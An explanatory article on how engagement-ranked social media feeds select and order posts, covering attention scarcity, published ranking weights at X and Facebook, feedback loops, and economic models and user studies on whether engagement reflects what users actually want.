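# Engagement-ranked feeds, scarce attention and the shaping of user preferences

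## Scarce attention and the ranked feed

Social media and video platforms hold far more posts and videos than anyone could look at, so software called a recommender system selects some for each user and puts them in order. An engagement-ranked feed orders items mainly by how likely the user is to click, comment, share or keep watching. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok all work largely this way. A chronological feed instead shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

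Researchers disagree about whether ranked feeds serve their users well, and about how much the feeds change what users want as well as responding to it.

### Why abundance forces selection

The economist Herbert Simon made the case for selecting information in 1971, before the web existed, in a talk entitled "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". He compared information to rabbits, which make lettuce scarce by eating it. Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, he argued in a passage reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist (2015), so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" and a need to share that attention out efficiently. Attention scarcity is this limit on how much a person can attend to. Because of it, any choice of what to show people also affects what they don't see.

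On this view, most of the cost of information is the reader's time. Simon told friends to include their reading time when working out what the New York Times cost them, and the result alarmed them. More information can therefore make matters worse. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) includes an extract about a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind whenever there was a lot of world news. The ministry bought much faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether its officials, including the minister, could cope with more messages. Simon's rule was that a machine relieves people only if it takes in more information than it puts out.

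Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the same panel, had reservations about how much information Simon was willing to discard. He said that paying attention involves several steps, from noticing that something does not fit, to interpreting it, to learning whether one's response was right, and that the whole cycle depends on memory. He wanted organisations to keep some redundancy, because a single bottleneck can cut everyone behind it off from relevant information. That worry applies with some force to Facebook, which ranks news of friends and the wider world for more than two billion people (Facebook, 2021).

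Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023), in *The Economics of Attention*, define attention as the "selective allocation of a scarce, rivalrous mental resource". It is rivalrous because attention given to one task is unavailable for another. They cite a 1957 experiment in which people who heard a different passage of prose in each ear could follow only one of them, yet had little trouble with a single passage at double speed. They also criticize the old comparison of attention to a bottleneck, because most information never gets through, whereas everything in a bottle eventually does.

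Researchers disagree about how much control people have over what they pay attention to. In models of rational inattention, which Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2023) review in *Rational Inattention*, people choose what to attend to, and that choice largely determines what they know. In other models, people have no control, and the most striking stimulus gets their attention. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz think both kinds of model are too simple, because a person's goals, the pull of the stimulus, and states such as boredom and curiosity all affect attention at once. If they are right, people only partly choose how many hours they spend on a feed, and nobody can tell from a log of those hours how much was chosen.

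Choosing on other people's behalf also confers power, because whoever sets the order of a list can bury a post without removing it. Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024) show why with a simple model in *Push and Pull*. A list's value to a user is the sum of each item's value to that user, discounted by position because attention runs out further down the list. Ranking software is often designed using a discount of 1/log₂(n + 1) for the item in position n, so the top item counts in full, the third counts half and the fifteenth a quarter.

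### Selling attention

The attention economy is the trade in which businesses gather people's attention and sell it, mostly to advertisers. Newspapers, radio and television did this long before the internet, by placing paid messages among things people wanted to read, hear or watch. Most large internet companies now earn their main income the same way, according to Loewenstein and Wojtowicz. Users pay no money, but each extra minute they spend on the platform gives the company more room for advertisements and more data to make money from.

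An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, links advertising income to ranking. Companies tune their feeds to increase the length of visits, the number of return visits and the amount of engagement, because these indicate how much attention they can sell. The essay concludes that feeds serve advertisers first and users second. This conclusion is slightly stronger than the premise supports, because users who find nothing worth seeing will leave, and advertisers then lose too. The interests of users and advertisers diverge when a feed can hold people's attention without giving them much in return. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz compare such material to "empty calories" and note that it can create false beliefs, take up time that could be better used, and be unpleasant to see. A pop-up advertisement for a weight-loss programme, for example, can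 do all three.

Advertising does help people get paid for producing information, though. This is otherwise difficult on the open web, because anyone can use the information and one person's use leaves just as much for others. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this the internet's incentive problem, and advertising is one of the few solutions that have worked on a large scale.

Advertising only partly explains why platforms rank by engagement. In a separate essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a more technical reason. A company may want revenue, contented users or a healthier public life, but these goals don't determine which post its software should show a particular person at a given moment. Engagement can guide that choice because every post in the feed produces an immediate record of how the user reacted. A platform funded by subscriptions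 would presumably have the same incentive to use whatever it could measure immediately.

### From newest first to ranked

Shops had recommender systems before social media did. Amazon introduced one in the late 1990s and Netflix in 2000, both on the principle that customers who bought this also bought that. Social platforms made little use of the idea until the 2010s. In the 2000s Facebook and Twitter worked by subscription, with users receiving posts from the accounts they chose to follow. Platforms then added buttons for passing on other people's posts, which let a post spread from person to person. In the purely algorithmic design, software ignores who follows whom and shows each user whatever it predicts that user will engage with. Real platforms mix these designs, as Narayanan stresses, but over two decades they have moved towards the algorithmic one.

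Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006. According to a HuffPost timeline, the company made the feed update chronologically in March 2009, with Twitter's rise in mind, and made a ranked version the default that October. Some users protested. The early ranking formula, EdgeRank, was set largely by hand, with engineers deciding how much weight to give to a user's closeness to the poster, the type of post and its age. MarTech's *Facebook's News Feed Algorithm* reports that in August 2013 Facebook said it had dropped the name two and a half years earlier, when it added machine learning. In Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?* (2013), Facebook's engineering manager for ranking said that the median user had about 1,500 possible stories a day and that the software put about 300 of them into the feed.

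Other platforms followed. Until 2012 YouTube favoured the videos people were most likely to click on, which filled the site with misleading thumbnails. It then switched to ranking videos by expected watch time. Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, and Instagram did so at about the same time. Instagram reported that its users had been missing 70% of the posts in their feeds before the change. ByteDance launched TikTok in 2016, built around its recommendation algorithm. In early 2023 Narayanan described Facebook and Instagram as midway between a network-based feed and an algorithm-based one, under pressure from TikTok's success. Instagram had changed so quickly the year before that it provoked an outcry and had to undo some of the changes.

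Facebook justifies ranking by saying that without machine learning, promotional material and acquaintances who post all day could bury posts from a user's closest friends. The company has an obvious interest in making that argument, but the Instagram figure suggests that the problem is real. A chronological feed also drops posts that arrive while the user is away, and it rewards people who post most often. Narayanan accepts that overload makes some kind of ranking necessary in practice, but he blames many familiar faults of social media on ranking by engagement in particular. Simon's argument likewise establishes that someone must select, but leaves open what standard they should use.

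### Clicks, wants and attitudes

Engagement means recorded behaviour, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. A woman who plays a bread-making video to the end and sends it to her brother has engaged with it twice. The platform does not record whether she thinks about it afterwards.

A revealed preference is what a person seems to want, judging by their behaviour, while a stated preference is what they say they want when asked. A man who buys crisps every Friday reveals a preference for crisps, but he may tell his doctor that he would prefer to eat fewer. Engagement data record revealed preferences on a large scale. Wojtowicz and colleagues, whose own measure relies on such data, note that behaviour combines many motives into a number that software can use, but does not establish how closely what people attend to matches what is good for them. They name compulsive use and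 divisive political content as cases where the two seem to differ.

Here, a preference shift means a change in what a person wants that was caused by what a recommender system showed them. For example, a teenager who has never cared about chess might see chess clips for a month and begin to search for more. The feed may have created the taste, or it may have revealed an interest that any friend with a chessboard would have revealed. The record of clicks looks the same in both cases.

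A filter bubble is a narrowed range of content that results from personalised selection by software. For example, a user follows several newspapers and football clubs but taps mostly on football posts, and after some weeks the software shows him almost no news. If he had unfollowed the newspapers himself, this would not be a filter bubble, because the narrowing would have come from his own choice of sources.

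Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. A voter who rates her warmth towards her own party's supporters at 80 out of 100, and towards the other party's supporters at 30, has a gap of 50 points. The gap can widen even if her views on tax or schools don't change.

### Five effects

Complaints about feeds often run together five effects that call for different evidence.

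1. Time taken: the hours a person spends on a feed, along with whatever else those hours could have held. A phone's own log measures this well enough. Long use is not a loss in itself, and some of it fills time that would otherwise go to waste.
2. Use against one's own wishes: scrolling that the person would rather not be doing, or later wishes undone. Ten minutes can qualify and a contented evening may not, so the log cannot settle the matter and a researcher has to ask.
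3. Changed tastes: preference shifts in what people like to watch, read, hear or buy. Here a researcher needs to know what people wanted beforehand, and what they would have come to want with a different feed.
4. Changed political attitudes: movement in people's opinions on issues, or in affective polarisation. A feed can fill up with politics without changing anybody's mind, so a count of what people saw is not enough.
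5. Effects on society as a whole: harms or benefits that are more than the sum of what happens to individual users. Narayanan has in mind institutions such as journalism and science, which have their own ways of judging quality and lose some of their grip when reach depends on engagement. Damage to users' mental health, however widespread, he counts as harm to individuals.

A randomised experiment assigns people at random to different conditions, such as a ranked or a chronological feed. Any later difference between the groups, beyond what chance would explain, is then due to the feed and not to differences in who chose it. A standardised effect expresses that difference in standard deviations (s.d.), which measure how widely people's scores on the outcome vary, so readers can compare a result on a mood scale with one on a knowledge quiz.

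Platforms constantly run such experiments, called A/B tests, in which a random share of users gets the changed algorithm and the company counts how many of them open the app on a given day. The length of the test matters because short-term and long-term effects can differ. Facebook found that extra notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year. Narayanan argues that effects on society are even harder to detect because the method assumes that each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. If ranking weakens local newspapers, it affects people in both groups, as well as neighbours who have never opened the app, so comparing the two groups may show no difference.

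## How an engagement-ranked feed decides what to show

Software rebuilds a ranked feed almost every time a user opens it. The software gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user would react to each one, combines the predictions into a single score, and filters and arranges the posts that scored best. It also records what the user does next, which engineers use to train the next version of the prediction model. Most large platforms work this way, but X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network to have published parts of its code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Most of the public detail therefore concerns X.

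### Candidates and predictions

X published a major update to its code in August 2026, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent walkthrough, follows a single request through that code. One component, Thunder, fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, looks for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, which it uses to pick posts that are likely to be a good match. Together, the two components supply a few thousand candidates. Scoring narrows these to 50, and 35 reach the screen. A post that no component fetches can't appear, however well it would have scored.

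A model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of many possible actions on each candidate post. According to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Twitter's models drew on the content of the tweet, the user's past engagement, the author's record, and how often the two had interacted. The model combines such inputs into one number, z, for each action, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts z into a probability. If z for a like is −2.2, the estimated chance of a like is about 10%.

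In January 2026 X released a version of its feed algorithm that ranks posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the Grok-1 language model. The company said it had removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning the inputs its engineers had designed. People still decide how to use the model's predictions.

### Turning predictions into a score

The value model is the formula that does this. In its usual form it multiplies the predicted probability p of each action by a weight w and adds up the results:

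score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Twitter published its ranking weights in 2023, the first time a major platform had done so. A like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1.0 and a reply 13.5. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) and the online *Engagement Weight Calculator* both repeat these figures. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking Post A and a 0.2% chance of replying to it. Its score is 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.002 × 13.5 = 0.077. The same user has a 3% chance of liking Post B and a 2% chance of replying to it, so its score is 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 13.5 = 0.285. Post B ranks higher, although the user is more than three times as likely to like Post A.

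| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score, 2023 weights | Score, August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 0.2% | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| Post B | 3% | 2% | 0.285 | 0.115 |

By August 2026, X had cut the reply weight to 5 and left the like weight at 0.5. Post B still wins, but by a smaller margin. It wins whenever a reply weighs more than about 3.9 times as much as a like, so the outcome doesn't depend on the exact weights.

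These weights are easy to misread. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, an early commentary from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, repeated a calculation that one reply counted as much as 27 retweets. On the later figures, a reply has the weight of 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets. Twitter revised the file soon after releasing it, which may explain the difference. A more basic mistake is to apply the weights to past actions, when they apply to predicted ones. JOPR explains that the formula uses the chance that this viewer will report the post, regardless of how many people have reported it. Users who saw that a report has a weight of −234 in the August 2026 code were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to affect the score at all. For the same reason, a high weight on replies does not by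 itself mean that a company values replies above everything else.

Predicted negative responses can reverse the order of two posts. Tapping "not interested" had a weight of −43.2 in August 2026, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code. If the model gave Post B even a 0.2% chance of that response, and Post A none, B's score would fall to about 0.029 and B would rank below A.

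### Facebook's points for conversation

Facebook had faced the problem of Post B several years earlier. In January 2018 it announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), meaning exchanges between people, especially friends and relatives, over passive viewing. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents that listed the points for each type of interaction. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment earned 30. These points were then multiplied according to how close the two people were.

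A comment takes more effort than a like, so it was reasonable to treat it as a better sign that a post mattered to someone, but people also write long comments when they are furious. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, says publishers complained to the company that its incentives made them publish material they weren't proud of.

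Facebook revised the weights piecemeal. It had given the angry face the same five points as the other emoji, but reduced this in stages and set it to zero in 2020. The formula had also treated a comment as roughly the same signal on a baby photo as on a post about an election. Facebook later removed some engagement terms from the score for political and civic posts. Jonathan Stray, a Berkeley researcher interviewed alongside Iyer, believed that these were mainly predicted comments and reshares, and that Facebook had done the same for health posts. Two other platforms told a private workshop that they had done the same.

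X seems to be adopting a similar remedy. In November 2026 it added labels for posts that solicit replies, shares or clicks, and in early December its feed software began to check them. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies will not count towards the post's ranking. Mick could not confirm that the penalty was already in force, because one switch is missing from the public code.

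### What X's published code leaves out

The code Twitter released in 2023 did not contain the weights. The company stored them separately because it changed them often, and had to publish them in another file. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, counts this among the limits of publishing code. Twitter also withheld the trained models and the data behind them, on privacy grounds, so outsiders could not work out why a particular tweet had reached a particular person. Reach is hard to predict even from a known multiplier. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by between two and four, but the effect on their audience could have been smaller or larger, because users' reactions feed back into later rankings.

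Between August and early December 2026, the weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, and the weight of "not interested" went from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps. Copying a post's link had a weight of 20 in August, forty times that of a like, a figure Social Media Today also reports.

The list of predicted actions has also changed. The 2023 formula apparently ignored dwell, the time a user spends paused on a post. Narayanan was pleased by this, because people linger over trashy material that they would never share. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), which examines the company's 2025 code, lists dwell among 13 predicted actions, along with screenshots and bookmarks. The August 2026 version adds 0.004 to a post's score for each second of predicted viewing, so thirty seconds would add 0.12, more than Post B's entire score under the same weights. This comparison is rough, because the model may rescale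 its predictions before adding them up.

### Filtering and placing

JOPR describes several adjustments that X's August 2026 code makes to the weighted sum to get the final score. Most of them stop a few authors or topics from taking over the feed. An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. Another step demotes posts that closely resemble ones already chosen.

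These corrections can matter as much as the weights. If Post B came from a stranger, its score would drop from 0.115 to 0.086, still above Post A's. If it were also that stranger's third post in the batch, its score would drop to 0.038, below Post A's.

A separate system then decides whether the user may see each post, so X selects 50 posts in order to show 35. The system skips 26 checks on posts from accounts the user follows, including spam filters that catch a lot of spam but also some innocent posts. X accepts those mistakes when it is recommending a stranger, but is more reluctant to hide something the user asked to receive. A post can therefore reach its author's followers and nobody else. Finally, the advertising software may rearrange the posts so that ads appear only beside material it classes as safe for brands.

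### Position effects

The order matters because people choose partly by position, mostly without noticing. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 585 American adults who had used Reddit before. Each participant saw a screenshot of ten posts from Reddit's r/popular page, had two minutes to pick one to three they wanted to read more about, and then repeated the task with two more sets. The researchers rotated the posts, so the same post appeared at the top for some people and further down for others, with the same posts around it.

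Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place lowered the odds of someone choosing it by about 40%. In terms of probability, if 30% of people would pick a post at the top, about 20% would pick it lower down. Participants rarely mentioned position when explaining their choices, and they didn't rate the lower posts as less relevant, trustworthy or well made. Showing or hiding upvote and comment counts made no significant difference.

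The screenshots were static, and all ten posts had already done well enough to reach Reddit's front page. The effect of position is probably larger in a live feed, because many users stop scrolling before they reach the lower posts.

### Training on behaviour the feed has caused

An item's position in the feed affects how many clicks it gets, which biases the data the model learns from. If two videos are equally good but one gets a few lucky clicks in its first hour, the software moves that one up, the higher position brings it more clicks, and it then looks like the better video in the log. Engineers can partly correct for position because they know where each video appeared. They have much less information about videos the software never showed, because nobody had a chance to react to them.

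From 2016, Twitter kept a small group of users on a chronological feed as an experimental control. It trained its ranking models only on data from users with ranked feeds, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. But engineers routinely tested the models' predictions on the control group and used the results to help decide which features to launch.

In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (2026), Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach simulated how far such a loop can go without any help from users. They ran eight personalised algorithms on data about films, music and consumer products. In each round, every simulated user received 30 recommendations, picked one at random and rated it, usually close to four out of five. The algorithms then retrained on the enlarged data and recommended again. Over time, some of them offered a less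 diverse selection and increasingly favoured items that were already popular. Because the users picked at random, this narrowing came from the retraining and not from their tastes. Real users can ignore a poor recommendation, which should slow the process. Two standard methods of re-ranking the lists, to favour less popular items or to match each user's past mix of popular and obscure ones, had lasting benefits when the researchers configured them well.

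X's software deliberately interrupts its own feedback loop by promoting some posts that few people have seen. In the August 2026 code, it can move one such post, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed. If users respond, the model gets data it would otherwise lack. By December, X had raised the limit to 50,000 followers and was showing these posts only to people who read the language they were written in.

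### Why platforms do not maximise engagement alone

The software predicts clicks and replies, but executives care more about whether people will still be using the product next year. The economist Tom Cunningham argues in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) that platforms treat engagement as a means to long-run retention, which they usually measure by the number of people active each day. In the experiments he refers to, users with engagement-ranked feeds are 1–9% more likely to be active on a given day than users with chronological feeds, and spend 10–99% more time on the platform. At Meta in 2020, three months of chronological ranking cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

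Cunningham believes that companies would give up a good deal of engagement for a small gain in retention. As evidence, he points out that most publicly traded platforms report active users every quarter, and he knows of none that reports total engagement. He concedes that outsiders would find it hard to tell which of the two a company is pursuing, because most changes to ranking push both in the same direction. Teams often have targets for short-term engagement simply because it is easier to measure.

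Engagement measures a user's first reaction, which is a fair guide to the quality of a joke but a poor guide to the quality of a factual claim. Cunningham compares ranking news by engagement to selling apples by their looks alone, which would fill the shops with handsome, bland apples. Dishonest publishers make the problem worse because they can use any headline they can imagine, while honest publishers are limited to true ones. As a result, the most enticing headlines will be false more often than average. Readers become somewhat suspicious, but they keep clicking because an intriguing story is sometimes true.

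He supports this with leaked Facebook research from 2019, in which low-quality posts had higher predicted engagement. But he cautions that if the software already demotes low-quality posts, people will see only the ones engaging enough to overcome the penalty. Lower quality would then appear to go with higher engagement among the posts people saw, even if the two were unrelated among all the posts available.

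Cunningham's appendix works out how much weight quality should get. Put all the measures on a common scale, and let a be the correlation of engagement with retention, b that of quality with retention, and c that of engagement with quality. Under his assumptions, the best estimate of a post's effect on retention is:

[(a − cb) × engagement + (b − ca) × quality] / (1 − c²)

With invented values of a = 0.3, b = 0.1 and c = −0.2, engagement gets a weight of 0.33 and quality 0.17. If b were zero, so that quality on its own did not predict retention, quality would still get a weight of 0.06. Poor posts tend to be engaging, so their engagement scores overstate how much they help retention, and the quality term corrects for that. A company that cared only about keeping its users would therefore still want to know which posts were poor.

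Platforms' own experience is mostly consistent with this. After YouTube switched to watch time in 2012, clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. In 2019 Facebook removed the quality terms from its ranking for some users, and Stray says those users then used the platform less. Iyer says quality terms hurt a company's figures at first and take about two years to show a benefit, which makes them hard to defend to a manager with a quarterly target. There is also a good reason to value engagement itself, because a comment gives other people something to read and so can keep them coming back as well.

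Cunningham separates low-quality content from what he calls sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse and fiercely partisan politics. Demoting sensitive content often reduces retention, but platforms do it anyway, partly from conviction and partly because advertisers, regulators and journalists object to such material. Platforms also dislike being seen to judge it, so they may, for instance, penalise a pattern of sharing that tends to accompany hate speech, even though it would be more accurate to use that pattern as one signal in a system that detects hate speech directly.

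Companies can't measure a post's effect on retention from logs, because a user who returns next month has seen thousands of other posts in between. They mostly infer it from experiments and adjust their ranking weights accordingly, although some researchers have tried training systems to optimize for long-term use directly. Companies also use signals other than engagement. YouTube predicts whether people would call a video authoritative or sensationalist, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) draws on a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included people from seven large platforms. Stray, a co-author, says no platform has ranked by engagement alone since about 2014 or 2015, though Iyer thinks engagement terms still dominate.

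Surveys are the most direct of these signals. A platform asks a small number of users whether a post was worth their time, or whether they want more like it, and trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. The prediction then enters the value model with its own weight, like the predicted chance of a click. Facebook's question "would you like to see more posts like this?" apparently improved retention and several measures of quality. Other questions have been less useful than hoped. In Cunningham's experience, most survey answers closely track engagement, and users often rate misinformation as "informative" and worth their time.

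## Why what people click can differ from what they want

Survey answers and engagement agree about most posts, so a platform that ranks by engagement will rank many posts correctly. It will also make mistakes. Clicks and viewing times could mislead a company even if it wanted only to please its users and their tastes never changed.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate the problem with a party where a guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps and the host refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl. An equally empty bowl of salad would be much safer to refill, because the guest probably wanted to eat it. A platform has much the same problem as the host when it looks at how long people watched.

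### Impulse and deliberation

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two selves. The impulsive self responds only to the item on the screen, and if it likes the item, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. The deliberating self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app. They treat the deliberating self's preferences as the user's real ones. This is a judgement about values as well as psychology, because someone could reasonably count the pleasures of an idle half-hour too.

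Four quantities describe a visit to the platform:

- v is the average value of an item to the deliberating self, for as long as it remains interested.
- W is what the user could have gained by doing something else for the length of one item.
- q, the "span", is the chance after each item that the deliberating self still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness" or pull, is the chance that an item makes the impulsive self carry on.

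While the deliberating self is interested, the user gains v − W from each item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the items are worth nothing, but the user can't leave until one of them fails to catch the impulsive self. On average this takes another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs the user W. Adding the two phases together gives the expected length of the session and its utility, meaning the net benefit to the deliberating self:

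session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero. The table uses these formulas with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Session length (items) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More pull | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
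| Still more pull | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

If the platform finds videos that hold the deliberating self's interest for longer, sessions double to four items and utility also doubles, so maximising engagement serves the user well. If it finds videos that tempt the user more strongly to keep watching, sessions also double to four items, but utility halves. An analyst who sees only session lengths would report the same success in both cases.

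At p = 0.8, the user is no better off opening the app than leaving it closed. If the pull is any stronger, the deliberating self stays away, and engagement drops from six items to none. This may be why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users. Their engagement would have risen steadily until they left.

Pull can be good for the user, because a gripping video is often a better one. Suppose each item's value rises with its pull, so that v = 3 + p, while q stays at 0.5. The user's utility then peaks at 4.2 when p is about 0.29, slightly higher than with no pull at all. But a platform that maximises session length would raise p to about 0.85, where utility is again zero.

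Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed is not the best one for the user, it must have more pull than the best one, or a longer span and less value per item, or both. The second difference can arise without any impulsiveness, as when someone with a dripping tap has to watch a series of instructional videos because the platform didn't offer a short one that would have been enough.

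They also prove that maximising engagement is nearly optimal if no item has much pull and all items have about the same value. If p never exceeds m, and v is always within d of some typical value v₀, the user loses at most

2d × (session length under the best feed) + m(v₀ + d)/(1 − m).

If m = 0.05, d = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and the best feed gives four-item sessions worth about 8, the loss is less than 1. A platform can't observe p or v directly, but it can use surveys to check whether the changes that raised engagement also raised satisfaction.

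By the same formulas, break reminders would raise utility in some feeds and lower it in others. A reminder is like an item with no pull and no value that leaves the user still wanting something to watch, and in this model a mixture of items behaves like their average. Suppose one item in ten becomes a reminder with q = 0.95. In the feed with the most pull, sessions shorten from 6 items to 4.8, and utility rises from 0 to 1.2. In the feed where interest lasts longer and no item has any pull, the same reminders lower utility from 8 to 7.4.

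The model leaves out habit, so in it a long session today doesn't make tomorrow's harder to end. Experiments on habit and self-control suggest that this omission matters. The model also assumes users can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them. People who underestimate the pull of a feed would keep opening it even when visits left them worse off, so a company couldn't count on their leaving as a warning.

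### Creators who chase the metric

What a platform can show depends partly on its ranking formula, because creators make whatever the formula rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this as a contest in which at least two creators each make one item. They decide how much effort to put into quality and how much into tricks, such as sensational headlines or gratuitous offence. Users like quality and dislike tricks, but both raise engagement, and tricks raise it with less effort. Creators care only about getting their item shown and how much effort it takes to make. The platform knows how much trickery each user will tolerate, and it shows the most engaging item that the user would not reject.

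In the simplest version of the model, a user's utility from an item is

quality − tricks/t + b,

where t is the user's tolerance for tricks and b is the value of an item that nobody put any effort into. Engagement is just quality plus tricks. Suppose t and b are both 1 and tricks cost nothing. A creator who has put in 0.5 units of quality can add 1.5 units of tricks before the user's utility falls to zero and the user leaves. Any creator who adds fewer will lose the recommendation to a rival with the same quality, so they all go to the limit, and the user gets nothing from the visit. If the platform instead picked at random among the acceptable items, creators would gain nothing from either quality or tricks. They would post plain items, and the user would get 1.

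Immorlica and colleagues prove that, in the simple version, engagement ranking always leaves users worse off than random choice if users are identical, b is positive, and tricks take less effort than quality. This is more a criticism of competition for engagement than a recommendation of random feeds, which give nobody a reason to make anything good. Random choice is better for users only because a positive b makes even effortless items worth having. If b is zero or negative, users get nothing under either system.

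The result also weakens when users differ. In a related version of the model, about watch time, Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two types of user. Engagement ranking does better than random choice when the two types have fairly similar tolerance for creators' tricks, but does worse in other cases. Presumably creators who want to reach both types have to limit their tricks to suit the less tolerant one, which leaves the more tolerant users with some benefit.

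Another assumption of the model is that users know what an item is worth to them before they accept it, whereas real clickbait works only when they don't. Relaxing this assumption would probably make engagement ranking look worse. The model also leaves out creators' reputations, which could have the opposite effect, since readers learn which publishers have disappointed them.

Engagement ranking can even reduce engagement. If users vary widely in tolerance, each creator does best by catering to a narrow group, which is too small to justify much investment in quality. Ranking directly by quality would then produce more engagement overall. Most platforms couldn't do this precisely, because they can't observe quality.

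The model also predicts that quality and tricks go together, because an item with more tricks needs more quality to keep users from leaving. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users and found that tweets whose authors seemed angrier had more likes. The rank correlation was only 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Likes are also a doubtful measure of quality, since the anger itself may have attracted them.

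### What Twitter users said they wanted

Both models show how engagement could mislead a platform, but not how often it does. Measuring that requires asking people about the posts in their own feeds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; final version in PNAS Nexus, 2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

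The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds as standardised effects.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 s.d. |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 s.d. |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 s.d. |
| Reader's feelings about own political side | +0.08 s.d. |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 s.d. |
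| Reader wants more tweets like this: all tweets | +0.06 s.d. |
| Reader wants more tweets like this: political tweets | −0.18 s.d. |

People slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. Since the ranked feed keeps people on the platform for longer, on politics their behaviour conflicted with their stated preference. The researchers had expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, reasoning that a company would want people to come back. Readers did feel a little happier (0.12 s.d.), but their anger rose more (0.27 s.d.).

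Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological feed of the accounts people follow can't completely separate the algorithm's choices from the users' own. People often follow accounts that the ranked feed showed them, so the algorithm had already influenced the chronological feed. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they answered questions about tweets one at a time, unlike in normal scrolling.

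Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on people's answers, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-ranked one. But almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed, and fewer tweets came from political opponents.

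This makes it harder to divide people neatly into an impulsive self and a wiser, deliberating one. Agan and colleagues had found that ranking by stated preferences on Facebook reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be more deliberate than racial or religious favouritism, so that people would endorse it on reflection. The small pool of tweets could also explain the difference, because engagement ranking had chosen about half of it and civil tweets from opponents may have been rare. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

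A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the feeds of 715 American X users with their answers to a standard questionnaire on 19 personal values, such as tolerance and hedonism. Posts from accounts that people followed generally matched their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with them.

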